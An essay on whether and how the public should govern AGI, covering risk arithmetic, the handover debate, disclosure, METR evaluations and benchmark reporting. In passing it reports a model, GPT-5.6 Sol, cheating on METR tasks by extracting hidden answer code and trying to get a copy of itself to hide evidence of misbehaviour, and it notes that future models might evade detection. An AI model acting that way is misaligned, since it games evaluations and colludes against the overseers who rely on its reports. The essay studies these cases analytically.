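The company goes ahead even though society expects to lose heavily. As the last row shows, the company breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is 50%, while society breaks even at about 0.5%, the value of *p* that solves 5(1 − *p*) = 1,000*p*. At any risk between those two figures, the company benefits from a project that society should refuse. Below 0.5%, both benefit from going ahead, so the argument depends on the actual risk, which nobody knows.

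Charging companies for the risks they create, which an economist might prefer to holding votes, would not solve this problem. A company liable for the whole $1,000 trillion would expect to lose far more than it gained and would stop, but no company could pay that much, and bankruptcy would cap its losses. Even if full liability worked, it would make the company too cautious, because the company gets only a fifth of the gains. It would refuse any risk above about 0.1%, while society would accept up to 0.5%. Somebody therefore has to judge the risk beforehand. An expert regulator could do this, but one who doesn't answer to the people at risk has little reason to weigh their losses properly.

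The figures also leave out the value executives presumably place on their own lives, which may explain why several of them call for caution. But people who think the risk is very high are less likely to run such a company, and if several companies can each build AGI, the most optimistic one can decide for everybody.

A national vote would only partly fix the incentives. If a country gets $3 trillion of the gains and bears a fifth of the losses, its citizens expect to gain $2.97 trillion and lose $2 trillion, so they could sensibly approve a project that is terrible for the world. Fixing the incentives fully would mean including people in other countries in the decision, which the all-affected principle also requires.

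### Large and varied groups may judge better

The political theorist Hélène Landemore has argued that large, diverse groups can make better decisions than small groups of able people, because people who think differently notice different things and make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when they deliberate and vote. The leaders of an AI company are few and have much in common. If decisions about AGI are hard enough that no single perspective is reliable, a larger and more varied group should do better than those leaders.

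A majority vote of the public can be more accurate than one of better-informed insiders if the public's mistakes are more independent. Suppose 11 insiders each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, but share the same sources and assumptions, so they are all right or all wrong together. Their majority is right 70% of the time. If 101 members of the public are each right only 55% of the time but make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 84% of the time. The public loses this advantage if the insiders also judge independently, because the insiders' majority is then right about 92% of the time. The public also loses it if each member is right only 45% of the time, perhaps because of a common misconception, since the public's majority is then right just 16% of the time.

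The obvious objection to governing AGI democratically is that most people know little about how to train or test a frontier model, and a large group may share the same mistake on technical questions. People's errors are also never fully independent, especially if they all watch the same news. Defenders of expert rule can also point out that a small group could hire people with different views and get much of the benefit of diversity without involving the public.

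The best reply is to divide the work between the public and experts. For GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, a public panel could have set the release standard and left the testing to experts, who have no special knowledge of how much risk people should accept. The experts also have to be independent, because an employee whose shares would gain value from a launch is not a neutral judge of its safety.

*What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, by Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, makes the more modest claim that democratic governance is "particularly good at avoiding very bad outcomes". That would be valuable for governing AGI, since one catastrophe could outweigh many small improvements, but the short essay offers no evidence for it. Overall, the argument from collective judgment is a good reason to let the public decide questions about values and acceptable risk, but a much weaker reason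 to let it decide questions about engineering.

### Himmelreich's case against

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks that many calls for public participation are misguided. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), he argues that the demand to involve more people in more decisions about AI has weak foundations. He also argues that this involvement would duplicate existing institutions, use a lot of resources, create moral blind spots of its own, and be the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate the demand.

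Himmelreich thinks the case for public participation in AI has weak foundations, as Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) explain in *Beyond Participatory AI*. He argues that participation needs a justification because it takes time and money and may lead to worse decisions. He accepts that it is justified where an institution coerces people, has pervasive effects on their lives, or involves them in a system of cooperation, but he thinks AI adds nothing new in any of these respects. When a court uses an algorithm, for example, the coercion comes from the court, which already answers to the law.

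Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can no longer opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts depend on it. They call this a broader form of coercion. This stretches the word "coercion", since nobody uses force, but their related point that AI's effects are pervasive is stronger. Wielinga and Buijsman add that search engines and social media could not have their present influence without their algorithms, so it makes little sense to attribute that influence to the surrounding institutions alone.

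Himmelreich also published his paper before ChatGPT existed, when most debates about AI ethics concerned tools for tasks such as hiring and sentencing. A system that could do most cognitive work would plausibly have pervasive effects in its own right, so his test gives more support to democratic control of AGI than of résumé-screening software.

His objection about resources applies equally to AGI. The people with the most to lose often have the least time, money and organization, so better-off people may dominate an open process. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and asking them to govern AI rather than help design it, because design takes more unpaid thinking and mainly benefits the developer. These measures would help, but participation would still take considerable resources.

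Himmelreich wants to improve the democratic quality of the agencies and officials who carry out collective decisions, and doesn't conclude that companies should decide alone. He writes that the question is "not so much whether AI should be democratized but how". His position is compatible with a strong, accountable AI regulator. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight common skeptical arguments as misconceptions, but allow that democratizing AI may have drawbacks.

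### Speed and rivalry

Amodei thinks political institutions move slowly compared with AI. By his account, AI models went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Congress can take several years to pass a law. He fears that by the time Congress acts, AI could have gone from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

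Legislators who act early may not know enough to regulate the right thing, and those who wait may find the technology too entrenched to control. Amodei says this is why Anthropic at first supported laws that only required transparency. He thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules, modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety in the United States. In this June plan, the power to block models would cover only four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other risks grow faster. He proposed the same power again in November. He also wants safeguards against political favoritism.

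Amodei's comparison is an argument for preparing institutions that can act fast, not for leaving decisions to companies. A legislature can set the aims once and give an agency the power to apply them, so it doesn't have to vote on each model.

How much a government's slowness matters also depends on whether developers may proceed while it decides. A slow government loses control if developers may proceed until somebody forbids it, but if they need permission first, it delays AI instead, and people may wait years for useful products. Amodei worries about this delay in medicine, where a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. The developers themselves set the speed of AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their own work in 2026.

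Rivalry between countries makes it harder to govern AGI democratically. If democracies stop to deliberate, an autocracy might build AGI first and use it to dominate them. Amodei warns that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

The argument holds only if a lead in AI brings decisive power, deliberation would use up the democracies' lead, and the autocracy would not slow down as well. The second condition depends on how long the lead and the deliberation last. A country that is two years ahead can debate for six months and stay ahead, but one that is three months ahead may not be able to. Amodei would extend the lead by having democracies share advanced chips with one another and deny them to their adversaries, which would leave more time for safety and public debate.

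The third premise is the most important because it changes the calculation about risk. If a rival will certainly build AGI and run the same 1% risk of catastrophe, a country that stops gives up the gains without making anyone safer. If the rival would stop too, stopping is worth a great deal. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that democratic processes could enable political moves that reduce the pressure to race. They may be right, since a government with public backing can probably make more durable promises, but the rival still has to agree and let somebody check that it complies.

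Rivalry between countries is a better reason for quick decisions and international agreements than for private control of AGI. A democracy that gave up public control of AGI to beat an autocracy would lose part of what it was trying to protect.

### Handing decisions to AI

All these arguments depend on the premise that people should govern. In autumn 2026 some people concerned with AI safety questioned that premise, in a dispute over what became known as "handoverism". They hold that people's interests come first, but that aligned AI systems (those that reliably pursue the goals people intend) might serve those interests better if put in charge. They reject the view that AI should replace humanity whether or not people benefit.

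In one version of their argument, government is a service that exists to keep order, solve shared problems and help people live as they wish. If people would let a machine drive a bus because it crashes less often, they should also be willing to let one write laws if it writes better ones. Many human politicians are corrupt or incompetent, and people die because of their mistakes.

Another version starts from distrust of the people who would command AI. Today a would-be dictator needs soldiers and workers to cooperate, and they can refuse. Once machines can replace both, whoever commands the machines could seize power permanently. Requiring several officials to approve each order would help only until those officials conspired. It might therefore be safest to build military AI that is loyal to democracy itself and refuses unlawful orders. But democracy's survival would then depend on the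 machines' values rather than any human's.

A milder proposal would give each citizen an AI representative that learns the citizen's views and negotiates and votes on their behalf. The citizen could overrule it at any time.

Amodei gives the same reply to handover as to autocracy, that good decisions don't make up for the loss of self-determination. The service argument does seem to overlook that citizens disagree about what the state should do, as well as about how well it does it. An AI government would have to choose between their views, and being "aligned" doesn't determine whose goals it would follow. But people who care mainly about results may not be persuaded, and they could fairly ask how many lives self-determination is worth.

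Lazar and Pascal worry more about how a handover would happen. If AGI is better than people at the tasks of governing, institutions will have strong reasons to let it perform them. They may then let it choose which tasks to pursue, and finally let it set society's priorities, all without any machine rebelling. Lazar and Pascal add that decades of research on automation show that people supervise automated systems badly at critical moments. This is also a problem for the milder proposal, because a right to overrule one's AI representative does little good if hardly anyone pays attention to what the representative does.

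Some insiders doubt that good intentions will prevent this. thezvi quotes roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who finds it easy to oppose handing over control in principle but observes that organizations tend to give more and more of themselves to AI whatever their original goal. The writer Ruxandra Teslo reports that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks people could keep control by using AI to monitor other AI, but only if the rate of progress is also limited, and he doesn't know a good way to set that limit. thezvi concludes that no lab has a better plan than handover, and that the only less bad alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

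The most useful test of whether delegating power to AI is democratic may be whether people can take the power back. Voters already delegate most decisions to officials they can dismiss, and they could delegate to AI on the same terms. A permanent handover would be different, even if a majority approved it, because it would bind later voters who never agreed to it. But the right to dismiss an AI that runs the army and the economy would be hard to enforce unless the AI were built to accept dismissal.

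The two sides are closer on this narrower point than their November dispute suggests. In his June essay, Amodei proposed that autonomous weapons be subject to courts and legislation, and said that designers might train the weapons to seek out and respond to legitimate oversight. This is close to building machines that are loyal to democracy, except that Amodei wants people to keep giving the orders.

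### Whether to build it at all

If the public can only choose how companies build AGI, it has no say in the most important decision, which is whether to build it at all. The critics who reminded Amodei in November 2026 that nobody had voted for AGI also doubted that any public would choose to build a technology meant to replace its own labor. On this view, asking people what values a chatbot should have is closer to market research than to democracy.

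Lazar and Pascal made a similar case in 2024, arguing that public debate had focused on "guardrails" for AGI when it should also have covered whether to allow AGI at all. They cited human cloning as proof that societies can stop a technology they don't want. Maas and Moreno Inglés likewise think that real control includes the power to refuse a system, and note that organizers of participation exercises seldom offer that option.

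One argument against a public vote on AGI is that nobody voted on electricity or the internet, and a public veto might have blocked both. But the inventors of those technologies did not say that their inventions might end human life or make human labor obsolete, as some AI developers do. A more practical objection is that a company may never make a single decision to build AGI. Companies train a series of models, each somewhat better than the last, and people disagree about which of them counts as AGI, so a vote could be held before people agree on what it covers.

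The public can still be consulted on future decisions about AGI, although people who think consultation has started too late are right about past ones. Each larger training run is another decision, and so is each step towards letting AI build its successors. Legislators could require public approval before developers pass a particular threshold, much as they require permission before an energy company builds a nuclear plant.

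In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". In its press release, the institute complained that companies were pursuing a potentially dangerous technology without broad public consent.

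The signatories were unusually varied. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Steve Bannon, Apple's co-founder and Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, among them. The Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates and called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. A later count found 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. According to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the organizers' own polling found far more support for the statement than for the status quo.

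The signatories set two conditions, which give scientists and the public a veto each. The public could refuse superintelligence even if every expert agreed it was safe, perhaps because people wanted to keep their jobs or their say in how society runs. Scientists could also hold it back on safety grounds, however enthusiastic the public was. This sensibly combines expertise with consent, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence.

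The statement's brevity probably helped it attract so many people, but it leaves difficult questions unanswered. "Buy-in" is an attitude, and the signatories don't say whether a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament would establish it, or in which countries. A company could also try to win the public over with advertising or persuasive AI. The prohibition would cover only superintelligence, so companies could still build AGI without asking the public. If AGI could then do most of the work of building superintelligence, there might be little time left to consult the public about it.

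## What would the public need to know to debate frontier AI?

To decide how much risk to accept while leaving the testing to experts, the public has to know what the experts found. People have long disagreed about whether ordinary people could use that knowledge well, and two American writers set out the main positions in the 1920s.

In *The Phantom Public* (1925), the journalist Walter Lippmann argued that no citizen could know enough to direct public affairs. He compared the citizen to a deaf spectator in the back row of a theater. He thought more education would not help much, because nobody has time to master every issue. Lippmann wanted insiders to deal with the substance and the public to step in only when insiders failed to settle a dispute. Even then, he thought people should rely on signs that an outsider can read rather than try to judge the merits. One such sign is whether each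 side is willing to submit its claims to an inquiry.

The philosopher John Dewey answered Walter Lippmann in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). Dewey accepted much of Lippmann's diagnosis but blamed the conditions of public debate more than the abilities of the public. He wrote that the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. Citizens need to be able to judge what other people's findings mean for their common concerns, even if they don't carry out the investigations themselves, so somebody has to get those findings to them in a usable form.

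Dewey's wearer can complain only once the shoe pinches, which may be too late for a technology that could do irreversible harm. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to steer, but nobody knows yet what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, businesses and habits have come to depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive. The dilemma was one of Amodei's reasons for supporting only transparency laws at first. Disclosure is a sensible response because people can learn about a technology while they can still steer it, but it works only if they get the facts early and somebody can act on them.

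### Six requirements

Lippmann and Dewey together suggest a fairly modest standard. People don't need to know how to train a model, but they do need the findings that affect them and some way to tell whom to trust. For frontier AI, that means:

1. facts about what the most capable systems can do now, including unreleased ones
2. the rate of change, including how far AI is automating AI research
3. prompt reports of incidents
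4. the uncertainty behind important claims, and any disagreement about them among people who have studied the evidence
5. sources that are independent of the developers
6. a decision that is still open when the debate takes place

To debate current AI capabilities, the public would need to know about unreleased models, because released models lag behind them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four researchers from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that anyone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Data on the internal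 models ruled that out. Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

People also need to know what AI does badly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's capabilities index.

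The public would need to know how fast AI is improving, because a snapshot of capabilities doesn't tell people how long they have to prepare. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, a capability that voters expected in two years would arrive in one. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, which matters because better AI could speed up the research further.

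OpenAI has published figures on how well its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) do research. They completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI's staff said people still supplied most of the key ideas. OpenAI wants all labs to disclose signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic (2026) promised in May to publish more about how AI tools had sped up its work, and listed how to measure the overall speed of AI research as an open question. Until someone answers that question, developers should publish their methods along with their results.

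The public would need to know about incidents, because they can reveal problems that testers did not think to look for. OpenAI, for example, told METR about incidents in which its model GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. Outsiders need such reports promptly so that patients whose records an AI system has accessed can protect themselves and other developers can check their own models for the same fault. Companies may fairly object that early accounts are often wrong. Air accident investigators deal with this by publishing a preliminary report within weeks and their findings on the cause much later.

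A count of incidents can mislead, though, because a company that looks harder will find more. METR (2026) found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving, and wrote that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

The public would need to know how uncertain experts are about frontier AI and where they disagree. METR would not have been surprised if AI had really been speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of 1.3 or 3. At 1.3, voters would have most of the time they thought they had, and at 3, only a third of it. Companies can easily leave out such doubts when they summarize. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document,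 Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and added that it might plausibly exceed that figure. METR, which had seen the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Some informed people think the alarm is overdone. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the companies' own data to estimate that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, far below what popular charts imply. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute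 (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. Both claims could be right, since money also buys researchers and experiments, but a public that heard only one would be badly informed.

The public would need sources independent of AI companies. Faster research pleases investors but worries regulators, so a company has reasons to describe the same figure differently to each. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR did its work. Outsiders also catch honest mistakes. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey it cited was weak evidence.

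Outside evaluators can check unreleased systems. METR's first *Frontier Risk Report* drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). But companies give this access at their own discretion, as Mother Jones notes, and an evaluator who can lose it has a reason to soften criticism. Lippmann's outsider might therefore ask whether a developer has given access to an inspector it can't dismiss.

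People need to learn about a decision while it is still open to have a say in it. Learning about it afterward can only help them assign blame and choose better next time. METR finished its work at Anthropic on October 29 and published it on November 5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had already trained all three unreleased models by then. It had postponed the main training run of its next flagship model until January, so in theory the public had about two months to debate that one. People who wait for certainty will usually miss such a chance, which is another reason for developers to publish uncertain evidence and label it as uncertain.

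### Three time horizons for one model

Publishing a number can leave people worse informed if they don't know how somebody produced it. METR's time horizon is a good example, because it is one of the most widely shared measures of AI progress. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of software tasks, then has a model attempt the same tasks. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to the decline. In simplified form, the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t* is:

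*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *b* sets how steeply success falls, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the time horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running.

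When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, it estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it excluded the cheating attempts, it lost all its data on several informative long tasks, and the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate exceeded 270 hours.

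METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other test scores supplied by OpenAI, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when you're barefoot and over 3,000 in boots.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, accounted for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons themselves. Even a reliable trend needs careful reading, because equal proportional increases are not equally difficult. *On the estimation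 and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models to show that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The tasks also favor work that a computer can check. In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgment (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

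### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The foundation that runs it, ARC Prize, tested GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses and published both results the day the model launched in September 2026. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations.

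On ARC-AGI-3, the choice of harness affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features and its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score on the standard harness. Both results are valid, but the standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, while the result with OpenAI's features is a better guide to what a customer could build with Astra.

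OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the higher score in its opening lines. Many outlets then compared that score with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard harness. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that it made this comparison too, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair one. That is still an enormous improvement, so an honest report would also have been newsworthy.

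A reporter in a hurry could have written a different headline from each of the five figures. For each figure, the last column gives a sentence that would have kept the headline from being misleading.

| Figure | Likely headline | Honest sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | OpenAI model works alone for 11 hours | If cheating counts as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol completes about half the software tasks that take a skilled person 11.3 hours, but the true figure could easily be 5 or 40 and METR doesn't consider the estimate robust. |
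| 71 hours | AI can now do almost two weeks' work | Without the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, METR had too little data on long tasks to tell whether its horizon was days or years of work. |
| Over 270 hours | AI can now do seven weeks' work | GPT-5.6 Sol passes 270 hours only if exploiting the test counts as doing the task, and METR's tasks can't reliably measure anything that long. |
| 62.7% | New AI still struggles with games people can solve | On the same basic setup as other companies' models, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, up from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. |
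| 99.9% | AI aces test of general intelligence | With OpenAI's own memory features, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a set of self-contained games, and ARC Prize does not claim that this makes it AGI. |

### Forecasts of different things

Forecasts cause similar confusion. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a series of milestones. An early one is the automated coder, an AI that could do all of an AI company's programming. According to Mother Jones, the project's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote in November that the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, now seemed likely in 2027. That implies an automated coder by 2027 at the latest, since the project expects AI to take over coding before the rest of AI research. Now suppose a survey of other experts gives a median date of 2050 for AGI.

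Experts whose AI forecasts seem to conflict may be answering different questions. One newspaper could report that experts expect runaway AI next year, and another that they expect AGI in 25 years. Suppose the AGI forecasters were asked when AI would outperform top professionals in every job that isn't mainly physical. AI could replace every programmer in 2027 and still fall short of that standard for years if it remained worse than a good teacher or negotiator.

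The 2050 date might also be conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. If the experts thought that 80% likely, their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2050 would be only half of that, or 40%. A survey from before November would also have missed METR's findings about Anthropic.

The first forecast could be honestly reported as "Kokotajlo, one of the more alarmed forecasters, expects AI to start rapidly speeding up its own improvement in 2027." The second could be reported as "The median expert thinks that if AI surpasses top professionals at every desk job this century, it is as likely to do so before 2050 as after."

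These sentences don't resolve the disagreement about what would follow once AI could do AI research. Kokotajlo expects AI to master most other work soon afterwards, while someone who predicts 2050 presumably expects AI to start doing AI research later or to spread to other work more slowly. Voters could usefully debate this without first agreeing on a date. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a plan is bad if it assumes that superintelligence won't arrive in 2027 or if it fails when superintelligence takes longer.

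### What developers may keep secret

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. A detailed account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen could help the next person who tried. If a company describes a security flaw before anyone has fixed it, attackers can use it. Training methods are valuable to competitors.

These reasons justify different amounts of secrecy. A security flaw usually justifies a delay, because the developer can publish the details once it has fixed the problem. The danger of misuse may justify keeping a recipe secret forever, but the developer can still tell the public that the model was able to supply one. Trade secrets are harder to judge, because the company that profits from the secrecy usually decides what counts as a secret.

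Anthropic relied on more than one of these reasons in November. METR had written a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information from the published version to cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post that ETV Bharat reprints. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

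The worry that publishing evidence of rapid progress would give rivals a roadmap has some merit, since a race between better-informed labs could be more dangerous. But rivals would learn something from almost any good evidence of this kind, so the same argument could justify hiding most of what the public needs to know. It also gives Anthropic no reason to withhold the evidence from a regulator that doesn't train models and keeps its files secure.

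Bank examiners read a bank's loan files and keep their findings confidential, while the bank publishes its accounts. An AI regulator could work in roughly the same way, with access to test results for unreleased models, the methods behind an acceleration, unfixed flaws and full incident logs. The public would get the regulator's conclusions, the range of uncertainty, and a description of what the regulator had withheld and whether its conclusions depended on it. METR already does some of this, with a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

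METR, which is not a regulator, defended confidential sharing as valuable in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. It wrote that the public should not rely on such an evaluation as formal oversight. A developer should be able to ask a regulator for a redaction, but not to insist on it. Elected representatives would also need a way to see the full version, so that someone answerable to voters could check the regulator. thezvi supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for this purpose.

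Even a trustworthy regulator can't keep a secret on the public's behalf if knowing it would change what people want. A regulator can confidentially check how Anthropic doubled its pace, but voters need to know that the pace has doubled because they may want to slow it down.

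## Do developers tell the public enough, and who checks them?

Most of what outsiders know about unreleased AI comes from the companies that build it. OpenAI has set itself a high standard for sharing this information. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) opens with the claim that AGI "must be democratically governed", and that this is possible only through an informed public debate. OpenAI thinks that disclosing particular risks, incidents and safeguards isn't enough, and that people also need to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside the labs and how far those systems are driving research.

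### What developers publish about where AI is heading

A developer usually publishes a system card when it releases a model, but its staff may have been using the model for months by then. Some developers now include an estimate of how fast they are progressing. In the card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated that it was progressing at 1.7 times its earlier pace, according to Infobae.

Developers also study how customers use their models. For its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) analyzes conversations that consumers and businesses have with Claude, and past editions sorted the tasks by occupation and wage. The index helps show which jobs AI is changing, but it covers only models that people can already use.

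Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, 2026, was more directly about the future. Some of its evidence came from public tests such as CORE-Bench, in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. Anthropic argued that such tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so it added figures from inside the company. Claude was writing over 80% of the production code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024.

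It is hard to know what an eightfold increase in code means for research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if each line of code is as useful and concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled what each Anthropic researcher gets done. But if Claude uses twice as many lines to do the same job, the increase is effectively fourfold. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him, and he notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

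MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an outside study that tested Anthropic's June claims. Members of the study's team had publicly doubted that AI would soon be able to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). They disclosed this in the paper and conceded that nobody can run such a study without bias.

OpenAI's September report gives more detail about daily work. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every one worked by people in the research organization. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

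OpenAI was fairly candid about the weaknesses of its data. It reported that researchers were running more experiments than ever, but that they also had much more computing power. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. It concluded that agents were "meaningfully accelerating" research but didn't estimate by how much. It later published data on the perplexity of its models over time, which thezvi called an excellent sign in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

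The most useful part of the report for public debate may be its account of what happened when OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, OpenAI began requiring researchers to run Astra in more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power they used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. But they used 17.2% more on other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall, so by these figures the total fell by only about 2%. Voters who want to slow AI down would need to know this, because a rule that restricts one model may move the work to another.

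### What it means for Claude to "lead" 26% of research

On September 17, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic calls this measure its R&D Automation Index and plans to update it regularly. The index uses a scale designed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI "collaborates" at AL3, where it does large parts of a task under close human direction. It "leads" at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

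More than 90% of Anthropic's research was at AL3 or above in August, and Anthropic found none at AL5. If 26% was at AL4, then roughly 64% or more was at AL3. These figures are easy to misreport. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Claude leads 26% of the work and "also collaborates" on about 90%, which would add up to more than 100%.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks from internal records of its work, including Slack messages. Covering a whole company this way takes little effort, but the rater belongs to the same family of models whose contribution it rates, and it has access only to what people wrote down. The line between "close human direction" and supervision is also blurry, which matters because so much of the work falls just below it. If slightly more generous ratings moved a tenth of the AL3 work up a level, the 26% would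 become about 32%.

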